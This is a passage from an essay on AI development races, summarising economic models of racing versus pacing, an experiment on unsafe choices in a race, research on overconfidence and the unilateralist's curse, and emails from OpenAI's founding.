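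In this model, racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing means that two level companies at the threshold advance only as fast as it does. A company's profits grow at rate a as its own capability rises and shrink at rate b as its rival's rises, with a larger than b. Which behaviour can last depends on the effective hazard, a single figure that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold:

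| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below (1 − k)(a − b) | racing, but not permanent pacing |
| between (1 − k)(a − b) and (1 − k)a | racing or pacing |
| above (1 − k)a | pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth when both companies race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, racing is more profitable for both, so neither is mistaken about its own interests. They ignore everyone else's interests, because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only lost profits. The upper boundary is the profit growth a company gives up if it paces while its rival races. If the hazard is between the two boundaries, both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither wants to pace alone.

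In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a = 2, b = 1 and k = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and their discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company per unit of current profit, and racing about 0.34. Pacing is therefore better for both companies and can last.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies know the hazard. If both instead believe it is 0.4 when it is really 0.9, racing seems worth 0.42, so both abandon pacing and each ends up with 0.34. The change in their estimate of the hazard is enough to move them from the middle row of the table to the top one.

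A mistake by one company would be enough to make both race. If only the first company thought the hazard was 0.4, it would race, and a rival that estimated the hazard accurately would do best to race too. The rival would have reason to slow down by itself only if the hazard were above 1.

Overconfidence about future safety research has the opposite effect in this model, making companies more willing to pace. If they believe that safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, they expect pacing to reduce their growth less, and the boundaries they perceive fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A developer that overestimates how quickly it will make its systems safe may therefore find waiting easier, although overestimating how safe they already are gives it less reason to wait.

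### Hidden capabilities

Companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment and produce neither profit nor risk until then. Under this assumption, a company can race in secret while its rival is still pacing, and the rival finds out too late to undo the lead.

Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper boundary, but if the hazard is in the middle range and never exceeds that boundary, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. If the companies thought the hazard was 0.6, the limit would be only 0.09. With a longer delay, pacing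 would still be better for both, but a company would find a brief secret sprint worth the risk. Underestimating the hazard therefore makes an agreement more vulnerable to secrecy even when it does not destroy the agreement.

This gives companies a reason to want their internal progress disclosed, as long as their rivals' progress is disclosed too.

### More companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and success is more likely to end in disaster.

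Above a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the companies, yet they still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning. Dziuda and coauthors add that this incentive could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Common rules would relieve each company of the pressure to match its rivals.

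Extra resources always speed up development in their model. Whether they also increase the danger depends on the number of companies, and the effect reverses at the same critical number. With few competitors, giving each company more resources can make the outcome safer, because the company spends part of them on safety. The model also suggests that a company that can credibly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down.

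### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each spend 5% of their computing power on safety research and decide what share to spend on capability research. Slower progress gives the safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three.

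Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points, because the labs lose only a month's interest on their future gains. A lab that decides alone needs more, for two reasons. Its own research accounts for only a third of the hazard but endangers everyone, and it bears only its own part of that danger, so the figure triples to 0.75. It also risks losing a commercial prize to a faster rival, which adds another 7.5. In symbols, the total is

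Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the labs' total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to 8.25 percentage points.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
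| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% in the first row from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs would spend 50% on research, and chose κ to produce that figure. Because he did not estimate these values from evidence, the calculation shows how strong the contest must be for accurate labs to race that fast, but not whether it is that strong.

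The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, he closes 91% of the gap between the risk from racing labs and the risk under the common rule. If he first makes each lab bear the whole hazard of its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither has a single correct share. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the contest's shares are 69% and 20%.

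In Gan's model, if one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. When he raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

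The number of labs has a large effect here too. Two labs would spend 11% on research and run a 53% risk, while four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. Gan gives each additional lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among the labs.

### The same speed from overconfident labs

Gan's model assumes that labs judge the hazard correctly, so he has to explain their speed by the contest between them. His equations could also produce the same speed with a weaker contest if each lab believed the hazard was only a third of its true size. Each lab would then see a third of the benefit of delay, so the incentives to hurry would need to total only 2.75 percentage points instead of 8.25. Interest and the harm to others would still supply 0.75, leaving the contest to supply 2 points instead of 7.5. A one-year lead would then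 multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.3, rather than the 2.5 in Gan's version.

An outsider could not tell these two industries apart by their speed. In both, labs spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk. Learning the true hazard would not change what the accurate labs do, because they already know it, but the overconfident labs would cut research to about 3% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 33%.

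If the contest is as strong as Gan supposes, labs that underestimate the hazard threefold spend 95% on research, and the risk rises from 75% to 81%. The mistake makes little difference because competition has already pushed the labs most of the way to their maximum speed. If one rule bound all the labs, the same mistake by whoever set it would double the risk from 6% to 12%.

To estimate how much of a real race overconfidence explains, we need evidence about what the companies believe and how much they stand to gain by arriving early, because we can't work it out from their speed alone.

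The prize raises a similar problem because its value is also a judgement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In Gan's model, lowering the prize from half to a quarter of the labs' total value, without changing the strength of the contest, cuts research from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. A lab might value victory partly because it expects to handle the technology better than its rivals. If so, some apparently ordinary commercial competition would come from that expectation.

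### An experiment with the risks on screen

Models of accurate players don't show how people actually behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In the two-player race described earlier, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, an unsafe choice moved them one and a half, and the winner received 100 units.

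A setback wiped out everything a player had earned. Its probability was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, someone who had made unsafe choices in half the rounds faced a 45% risk. Players could see their own accumulated risk, their opponent's, and who was ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither held. People in the 90% group made unsafe choices about as often as those in the 60% group. A standard test of willingness to gamble, given before the race, did not predict who would make unsafe choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

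The clearest result came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen safe development. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, being further ahead did not reduce the odds of another.

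Even the effect of the opponent's choice is smaller, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in a second analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Each choice also depends on everything that came before it, so none of these results shows that one player's unsafe choice caused the next.

The experiment suggests that people will take risks in a race even when they know what the risks are, and that a taste for gambling does not explain who takes them. It cannot show whether overconfidence matters, because the researchers did not ask players how likely they thought they were to win or avoid a setback, or whether they considered themselves more careful than their opponents. No player could be better at safety than another, since the same choices always carried the same risk. And because a setback hurt only the player who had it, no one could have been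 racing to protect the world from a careless rival.

### Confidence about winning

A developer can also overestimate its chance of winning the race, and this does not always make it try harder. In the Tullock contest, a standard model of competition, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a player spends x and its rival spends y to win a prize worth V, the player's chance is x / (x + y).

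Suppose the player thinks each unit of its effort counts m times as much as it really does. It then believes its chance is mx / (mx + y), and the amount that seems best to it is

x = √(yV/m) − y/m.

For a prize of 100, this gives:

| The rival spends | An accurate player spends | A player who thinks its effort counts double spends |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16, for a 20% chance | 25, and expects a 43% chance |
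| 16 | 24, for a 60% chance | 20, and expects a 72% chance |

In this model, an overconfident player spends more against a strong rival, because it sees a hopeless contest as worth fighting, and less against a weak rival, because it thinks it can win with less. A little more confidence raises the player's effort if it thinks its chance of winning is below one half, and lowers effort if it thinks its chance is above one half.

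If the two players are equal but one thinks its effort counts double, the overconfident player settles at an effort of about 23 and its accurate rival at 25. The overconfident player believes it has a 65% chance of winning, but its real chance is 48%.

The result is different if the player underestimates the cost of effort. A player who thinks each unit of effort costs half what it does will put in more effort against any rival. Against an equally able opponent who knows the true cost, that player settles at 44 units and the opponent at 22, so the player wins two times in three but spends more than it thinks. A developer that underestimates how much safety it loses by hurrying is in a similar position.

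Effort in such a model could mean money, staff or computing power, none of which necessarily makes AI more dangerous. If effort means skipping safety tests, a developer that is too sure of its lead may be more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that overestimated its margin would take more precautions than its actual lead allowed, and a less careful team could overtake it. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people took greater risks when their chance of winning was low, which also suggests that confidence about winning can make people more cautious.

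Unlike confidence about speed, confidence about safety always makes a developer in the contest model want to spend more, because a developer that thinks its own AI is much more likely to turn out well than its rival's places a higher value on winning. Against a rival that spends 16, a developer with accurate beliefs spends 24. If it overrates only its speed, as in the table, it spends 20. If it overrates only its safety and so values the prize at 200 instead of 100, it spends 41. If it makes both mistakes, it spends 32.

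## Where the belief comes from: self-serving judgement and selection

A developer that overrates its own safety has more reason to race than one that judges it accurately. This overconfidence could arise in two ways, possibly at once. People may judge themselves and their colleagues too kindly. The people who build AI may also be those whose honest estimates happened to be too high, because people with lower estimates stayed out.

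### The better-than-average effect

People tend to rate themselves above their average peer, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Among about a million students who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, 70% rated themselves above average in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. In a survey of teaching staff at the University of Nebraska, 94% called themselves above-average teachers.

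Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined 124 articles covering 291 samples and 965,307 people, though five very large studies supplied about 920,000 of them. They divided how far people rated themselves above average by how much that difference varied from person to person, and got 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above average.

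Journals may prefer to publish striking results, which would inflate a figure like this. Most of Zell and colleagues' corrections for this bias lowered the figure only slightly, and the most severe lowered it to 0.50. People also seem to sincerely believe they are better than others. They will bet money that they can beat others on a test, and paying them to be accurate about their performance does not remove the bias. But people's ratings of their own ability track their performance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.29 across 22 earlier meta-analyses.

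### Rating oneself above average without a mistake

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that 78% of people can think they are above average without many of them having reasoned badly.

Benoît and Dubra's earlier *Overconfidence?* (2007) gives an example with three equally large groups of drivers. In any period, good drivers never cause an accident, medium drivers cause one with probability 40%, and bad drivers with probability 80%. Drivers start out not knowing which group they belong to. After one period, 60% of them have a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each driver with a clean record has a 5/9 chance of being good, a 3/9 chance of being medium and a 1/9 chance of being bad. These drivers should all rate themselves above average, so 60% of the population does, and nobody has made a mistake. The other 40% rate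 themselves low enough that the average belief across all drivers is still correct.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose two developers have each finished a project without an accident, and neither knows the other's record. Each estimates its own chance of an accident next time at 22% and its rival's at 40%. The perceived gap is 18 percentage points. In the earlier example of two developers with one goal, a gap of about that size made racing the best choice whatever the rival did. With these figures, both developers in a pair would have clean records 36% of the time. Benoît and Dubra reject the economist Colin Camerer's earlier claim that two firms with a common prior cannot each think it is more likely than the other to be the more skilled.

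If the two developers exchanged records, each would see that the other's was just as clean, and the gap would disappear. A developer's private evidence can therefore excuse its belief that it is safer only until it sees its rival's record. After that, the belief needs some other justification.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give a test that can distinguish real overplacement from the innocent kind. Suppose a fraction x of a large population believes that it has at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y. If these people are right about their chances, at least qx of the population must actually be in the top y. But only y of the population can be, so the beliefs are defensible only if

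qx ≤ y.

This places almost no limit on claims about the top half, since nearly everyone could rationally think it slightly more likely than not that they are above the median. Claims about a smaller group are more revealing. In a study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 82.5% of American participants placed themselves in the safest or most skilled 30% of drivers. If each of them thought this was at least 50% likely, at least 41% of the group would have to be in the top 30% for those estimates to be accurate, which is impossible. But Svenson did not ask how sure they were.

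Benoît and colleagues used bets to test whether people overrate themselves relative to others. They told 129 people in Pittsburgh that they would take an easy quiz of maths and logic puzzles. One choice was between $10 for scoring in the top 30% of earlier test-takers and a 50% chance of $10 from drawing a poker chip. No more than 60% could rationally prefer to bet on the quiz. Across this experiment and a second one, also with easy quizzes, they found more confidence than rational people could have had, although not every test showed it. They list four other sound experiments, two that found overplacement and two, including Moore and Healy's, that did not.

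Two features of the experiment weaken its evidence of overconfidence. Benoit and colleagues' published version rules out only the explanation that participants were rational and cared about nothing but money, and some may have enjoyed betting on themselves. The researchers also advertised for people willing to bet on their own performance, and chose the wording to produce data that looked confident.

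### Hard skills and moral qualities

Moore and Healy's students ranked themselves too low on hard quizzes. Zell and colleagues found the same reversal in seven samples that asked about both easy and hard abilities, where the effect was 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones. If the differences again follow a bell curve, only about 30% of people rate themselves above average at a hard skill. People seem to think about their own ability and neglect everyone else's. For example, someone who juggles badly rates herself below average, even though most people juggle badly.

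Alignment is hard too, so developers may not overrate their skill at it relative to their rivals. But the belief "we would do it better" is partly about character, which includes being careful, honest about risks and willing to use power for other people's benefit. The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), and the strictest correction for unpublished results reduced the figure for abilities to 0.09.

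Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to measure how much of this people could justify. They asked 270 people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and to rate how desirable each trait was. The traits concerned morality (such as honesty and fairness), competence (such as being knowledgeable and hard-working) or sociability (such as warmth). On a seven-point scale, people rated their own trustworthiness at 6.10 on average, and the average person's at 4.30.

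Some difference between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person is reasonable, because they know less about strangers and should rate them closer to the middle of the scale. However, a person's own traits are also evidence about other people's, and the more alike people are, the better that evidence is. Participants described their own morality in very similar terms, so each could have inferred that the average person would describe himself in much the same way, and had little reason to rate him so much lower.

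Tappin and McKay turned this into a calculation. For moral traits, each extra point of desirability raised self-ratings by 0.76 points and ratings of the average person by 0.21. Given how alike the self-ratings were, people who gave the average person those ratings could justify a figure of only 0.25 for themselves. The remaining 0.50 or so was unjustified inflation. The results for the other traits were quite different:

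| Traits | Difference between self and average person | Part that people could not justify | People who inflated their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.54 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Competence | 0.49 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.26 | −0.01 | 50% |

This answers Benoît and Dubra's objection better than counting the people who think they are above average, because it allows for people knowing more about themselves than about others. But it assumes that most people's claims to be moral are about equally justified, since Tappin and McKay did not observe how anyone behaved.

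If AI developers resemble these participants, the claims "we would use it better" and "our rivals would do it badly" both deserve more suspicion than "we are better at making AI safe". The claim about rivals is suspect because the unjustified difference appears when people rate others much lower than themselves. Tappin and McKay mention that such low ratings may be prudent, since trusting a dishonest stranger may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. In a race, though, distrust is also harmful, because it gives both sides a reason to cut corners.

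Evidence is mixed on whether feeling morally superior makes people behave worse. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* cites one study that found no relation between feeling morally superior and behaviour in games of trust and sharing, and another that found people acted more morally after criticising someone else had made them feel superior. A developer's high opinion of its own character might lead it to neglect precautions, or to take more of them to live up to that opinion.

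### Scientists who rate their own ethics

Most of this research uses students or online volunteers. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, studied working scientists, whose judgements about the honesty and care of their own work are closer to those AI developers have to make. They invited all 33,290 doctorate holders and doctoral students working at state-funded Swedish universities, and 11,050 answered.

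The survey listed eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research, disclosing commercial interests and trying not to harm people, animals or the environment. Respondents then rated how well they followed such rules compared with other researchers in their field. About 44% rated themselves better, 55% about the same, and fewer than 1% worse. The average rating was 0.74 standard deviations above the midpoint. Medical researchers rated themselves highest, at 0.88.

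Respondents also favoured their own group. When they compared their field with others, 29% said their colleagues behaved better, 63% said about the same and 8% said worse, which gives an effect of 0.35. This result was less consistent than the first, as the estimates for 16 of 38 smaller fields were too uncertain to rule out zero favouritism.

These figures do not prove that many of the respondents were wrong. Only 44% claimed to be better than their peers, and that many could be right. It is more suspicious that hardly anyone claimed to be worse, but even that could be partly accurate if a few researchers behave very badly and pull the average down. People who doubted their own ethics may have been among the two thirds who did not reply. Respondents also compared themselves with their peers directly on a single scale, a method that produced larger effects in Zell and colleagues' analysis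 than rating oneself and others separately.

The survey does show that scientific training does not stop people from giving themselves, and to a lesser extent their colleagues, the benefit of the doubt on ethics. Employees of an AI company could therefore be modest about themselves and still think too highly of the company.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means letting a wish for a conclusion affect how one collects or weighs evidence. Several experiments that Zell and colleagues review suggest it contributes to the better-than-average effect. In one, people who had just received negative feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who had received none. If they had been judging only from the information they had, the feedback should have lowered their ratings. In another, the researchers gave the "average person" the same score participants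 had earlier chosen for themselves, and the participants still rated themselves higher than average.

People also overrate themselves on the qualities their culture values. In three samples that allowed a direct comparison, European Americans showed a much larger effect than East Asians for individualistic traits such as independence (1.20 against 0.41). For collectivistic traits such as loyalty, the two groups were about equal (0.96 and 1.03). People overrate themselves more on vague qualities than on precise ones, presumably because they can define vague qualities to suit themselves. "Responsible" is vague, so a company that publishes a lot of safety research can take it to mean publishing safety research, and one that releases its products slowly can take it to mean being cautious about releases.

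Wishful thinking is only part of the explanation. People tend to rate almost any single person, even a randomly chosen stranger, above a group's average member. A developer that compares itself with "the other labs" is likewise comparing something it knows in detail with a faceless group. Zell and colleagues add that some of the evidence for wishful thinking also fits the theory that people look for information that confirms what they already believe about themselves, whether or not it is flattering.

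Someone who builds a technology that she thinks could kill everyone has an obvious reason to want to believe that her employer is the safest one, since the belief lets her regard her work as a service to humanity. She may then blame bad luck for an accident at her own lab and carelessness for one at a rival's. Lindkvist and colleagues cite a study in which people attributed their own moral behaviour to their character and their immoral behaviour to circumstances.

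Lindkvist and colleagues also cite research on how people justify misconduct on behalf of a group. People tend to exaggerate the importance of their own group's goals, and those who do are more likely to feel entitled to cut corners to reach them. If a company's goal is to save the world from careless developers, cutting almost any corner might seem worth it. They also speculate that people who are sure of their own ethics pay less attention to ethical guidelines because they see them as meant for others.

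A motive to believe something is not evidence that it is false. The belief may also come before the motive, as when a researcher concludes that one company is the safest and then decides to work there. In that case her colleagues would share her high opinion of the company because people with a low opinion of it never applied.

### The unilateralist's curse

Selection can produce overconfident builders even from a population with no bias. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several groups that want only what is best for everyone and could each carry out the same project alone. Each group estimates the project's value independently and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The project therefore happens if the most optimistic group thinks it worthwhile, however many others disagree.

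Suppose the project's true value is −0.5, so it would do more harm than good. Five groups estimate the value, each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A single group will get a positive estimate if its error exceeds 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. The chance that all five get a negative estimate is 0.69 to the fifth power, or 16%, so the project goes ahead with probability 84%. In general, if F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, V the true value and N the number of groups, the probability is

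1 − F(−V)^N.

The largest of the five errors averages about 1.16, so the most optimistic group will typically value this harmful project at about +0.66. More groups make the problem worse:

| Groups | Average of the largest error | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98% |

Groups that go ahead overestimate the project's value by 1.14 on average. A researcher who surveyed only those groups would find every one of them too optimistic, and might conclude that the sort of person who runs such projects is biased. If she also surveyed the groups that decided against the project, she would find no bias across all the groups.

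The effect is weaker if the groups tend to make the same errors. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and hear the same warnings, so their errors are probably correlated. If half of the variance in each estimate comes from an error that all five groups share, the largest error averages 0.82 instead of 1.16, and the chance that at least one group goes ahead falls from 84% to about 65%. If the groups make identical errors, the chance is 31%, the same as for a single group. But when the shared error is too optimistic, most or all of the groups are wrong together, and comparing their estimates will not reveal it.

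The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been a real case of this. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other physicists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

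The curse can affect unbiased groups, but only if they take their own estimates at face value. A more careful group would ask what it should believe if every other group had decided against the project, since that is the only case in which its decision matters. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such groups should be when projects are as likely to be good as bad and a typical error is as large as the typical difference between projects. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. For the project worth −0.5, that rule would cut the chance that at least one of four groups goes ahead from 77% to 24%.

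Too much caution also does harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes that acting alone is generally harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. But they argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good mainly because earlier societies deferred too much to authority. They also note that the problem is more severe when a mistake is irreversible. Losing control of a superintelligent system would be irreversible, unlike proposing a bad theory, which a scientist can retract.

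A vote among developers would not undo the selection completely. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some groups are unable to carry out a project only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. If AI companies voted on whether to continue, researchers who stayed out because they thought the work too dangerous would have no vote.

### From a bad project to a belief about oneself

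In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the project is worth the same no matter who carries it out. A developer that thinks itself the safest believes that the project's value depends on who carries it out, but selection can also act on this belief. Suppose many groups are considering founding an AI company. All would be exactly as safe as the existing developers, but each misjudges how its safety compares with theirs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A group founds a company only if it thinks it would be at least 10 points safer.

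About one group in six would do so. On average, the founders would believe they were 15 points safer than the existing developers, but none of them would be. In the earlier example, where racing reduced safety by 6 points, a perceived gap of 15 points was enough to make a developer race if its rival did. About 23% of the founders would see a gap of more than 18 points and race whatever the rival did.

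These founders would not be vain, but they would have failed to discount their estimate of their own safety. If groups rarely differ much, a group that judges itself 15 points safer than others has probably made an error in its own favour. If some groups really were much safer, however, selection would tend to draw founders from those groups, and part of their confidence would be justified. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is consistent with either explanation.

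### People who volunteer to compete

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested a similar form of selection in the laboratory. Players decided whether to enter a market that had room for a limited number of successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more players entered than the market had room for, their losses cancelled out the winners' gains. The ranking was random in some rounds and in others depended on a test of skill that players took after deciding whether to enter.

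More players entered when skill determined the ranking, which suggests that too many expected to do better than the others. This excess was much larger in sessions whose participants had volunteered knowing that their pay would depend on skill. These people may have been right to think themselves more skilled than the general public, but they forgot that they would be playing against others who had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect.

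A safety-minded AI company could make the same mistake. Its staff may be more careful and more worried about catastrophe than people in most industries, but many people at rival AI companies also entered the field because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to handle it well. The company could therefore be more careful than a typical technology company without being more careful than its rivals.

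Grieco and Hogarth offer another explanation of why too many people enter such markets. Most people dislike bets with unknown odds, but they may like them when the outcome depends on something they feel competent at. They would then enter contests of skill even without overestimating their chances. Their experiment supported this explanation and also found reference group neglect. In AI, too, some people may join a lab because they want to work on the hardest problem they are good at, whatever they think of the lab's chances.

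### When overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in a journal in 2011) presents a model in which competition often favours overconfident competitors, even though false beliefs lead to bad decisions.

In Johnson and Fowler's model, two players can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that player gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. A player claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger, but it cannot see exactly how strong its rival is. Johnson and Fowler then ask which level of confidence spreads when successful players multiply or others copy them.

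A simple case shows why overconfidence can help. Suppose each player either overestimates or underestimates its rival's strength by 10 points, with equal probability. A player that is 4 points stronger than its rival will see itself as either 6 points weaker or 14 points stronger. If it judges its own strength accurately, it will give up half of the contests it would have won. If it overrates itself by 10 points, it will claim the prize every time. A rival that judges its own strength accurately would contest half of these extra claims, so each one is worth r − c/2 on average.

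Overconfidence does harm against a much stronger rival. A player that is 14 points weaker would never claim the prize if it saw itself accurately. If it overrates itself by 10 points, it claims half the time, loses the fight and pays c. If the two situations are equally common, overconfidence pays when

r − c/2 > c, or r > 1.5c.

Johnson and Fowler find the same threshold for the whole population. When the prize is worth more than one and a half times the harm a fight does to each player, only overconfident players last, and they overrate themselves by exactly the size of the typical misjudgement. When it is worth less than a third of that harm, underconfident players do best. In between, both kinds can coexist, and accurate players can last only if misjudgements are small. If misjudgements vary in size, as they do in reality, overconfidence wins once the prize exceeds about 0.7 times the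 harm. That threshold falls to 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser.

If players never misjudged their rivals, the weaker one would always give way and there would be no fights. The more uncertain players are about their rivals, the larger the optimal bias. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect particularly strong overconfidence where the prize is large and the situation unfamiliar, as with new technologies or untested enemies. Advanced AI has both features. They also suggest that firms and states can pick up overconfidence by imitation, which works much faster than genetic evolution.

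The model concerns confidence about winning, so it helps explain why AI developers might keep believing they can get there first, but it does not directly explain why they believe they would build AI most safely. The belief about safety would spread in the same way only if it helped a company compete, perhaps by attracting researchers who would refuse to work for a developer they thought reckless.

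The costs of fighting also have to affect which players survive. The harm from a catastrophe could far outweigh any prize, but this may not favour the underconfident, for two reasons. First, only the extra danger that competition creates counts as a cost of fighting in this model. As in Tan's account of the race, a disaster that the rival would have caused alone harms a developer whether or not it competes. Second, imitation can only reflect harm that somebody has already suffered. AI companies compete for money, staff and customers every month, and the others can copy whoever wins. If confidence helps in those contests, it can spread through the industry long before any company has caused a catastrophe.

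## What AI companies say and do about being the responsible one

Several leading AI companies began because their founders did not trust an existing one. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started xAI to compete with it. Emails, court testimony and public statements show what many of the founders thought of themselves and their rivals, though the founders rarely gave probabilities.

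### The fear of Google that founded OpenAI

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI lab DeepMind the year before. In June 2015, Altman proposed a lab whose technology would belong to a foundation, and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

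Musk was mainly afraid of what DeepMind would do if it succeeded. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, he had suggested the name "Freemind" for the new lab to contrast with DeepMind.

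On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff large counter-offers. He told Musk that the staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned" but had "right on our side". They thought they were weaker than DeepMind but morally better. Tappin and McKay's participants also inflated their self-ratings most on moral traits. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

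These emails are good evidence that distrust of a rival can change what people do. By 2026 the leading labs had enormous commercial reasons to compete, so it is hard to isolate any other motive. But OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2015, and the hope of profit does not easily explain why donors would fund a new competitor to Google. Musk offered to cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors did not. Money still mattered to the researchers, whom Altman wanted to pay like startup employees.

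In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to distrust each other with control of AGI, as they already distrusted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and started to negotiate a for-profit structure. By OpenAI's account, Elon Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. That September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, wrote to him that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They also admitted that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean, because doing so had seemed "so hubristic". Musk left OpenAI's board the following February.

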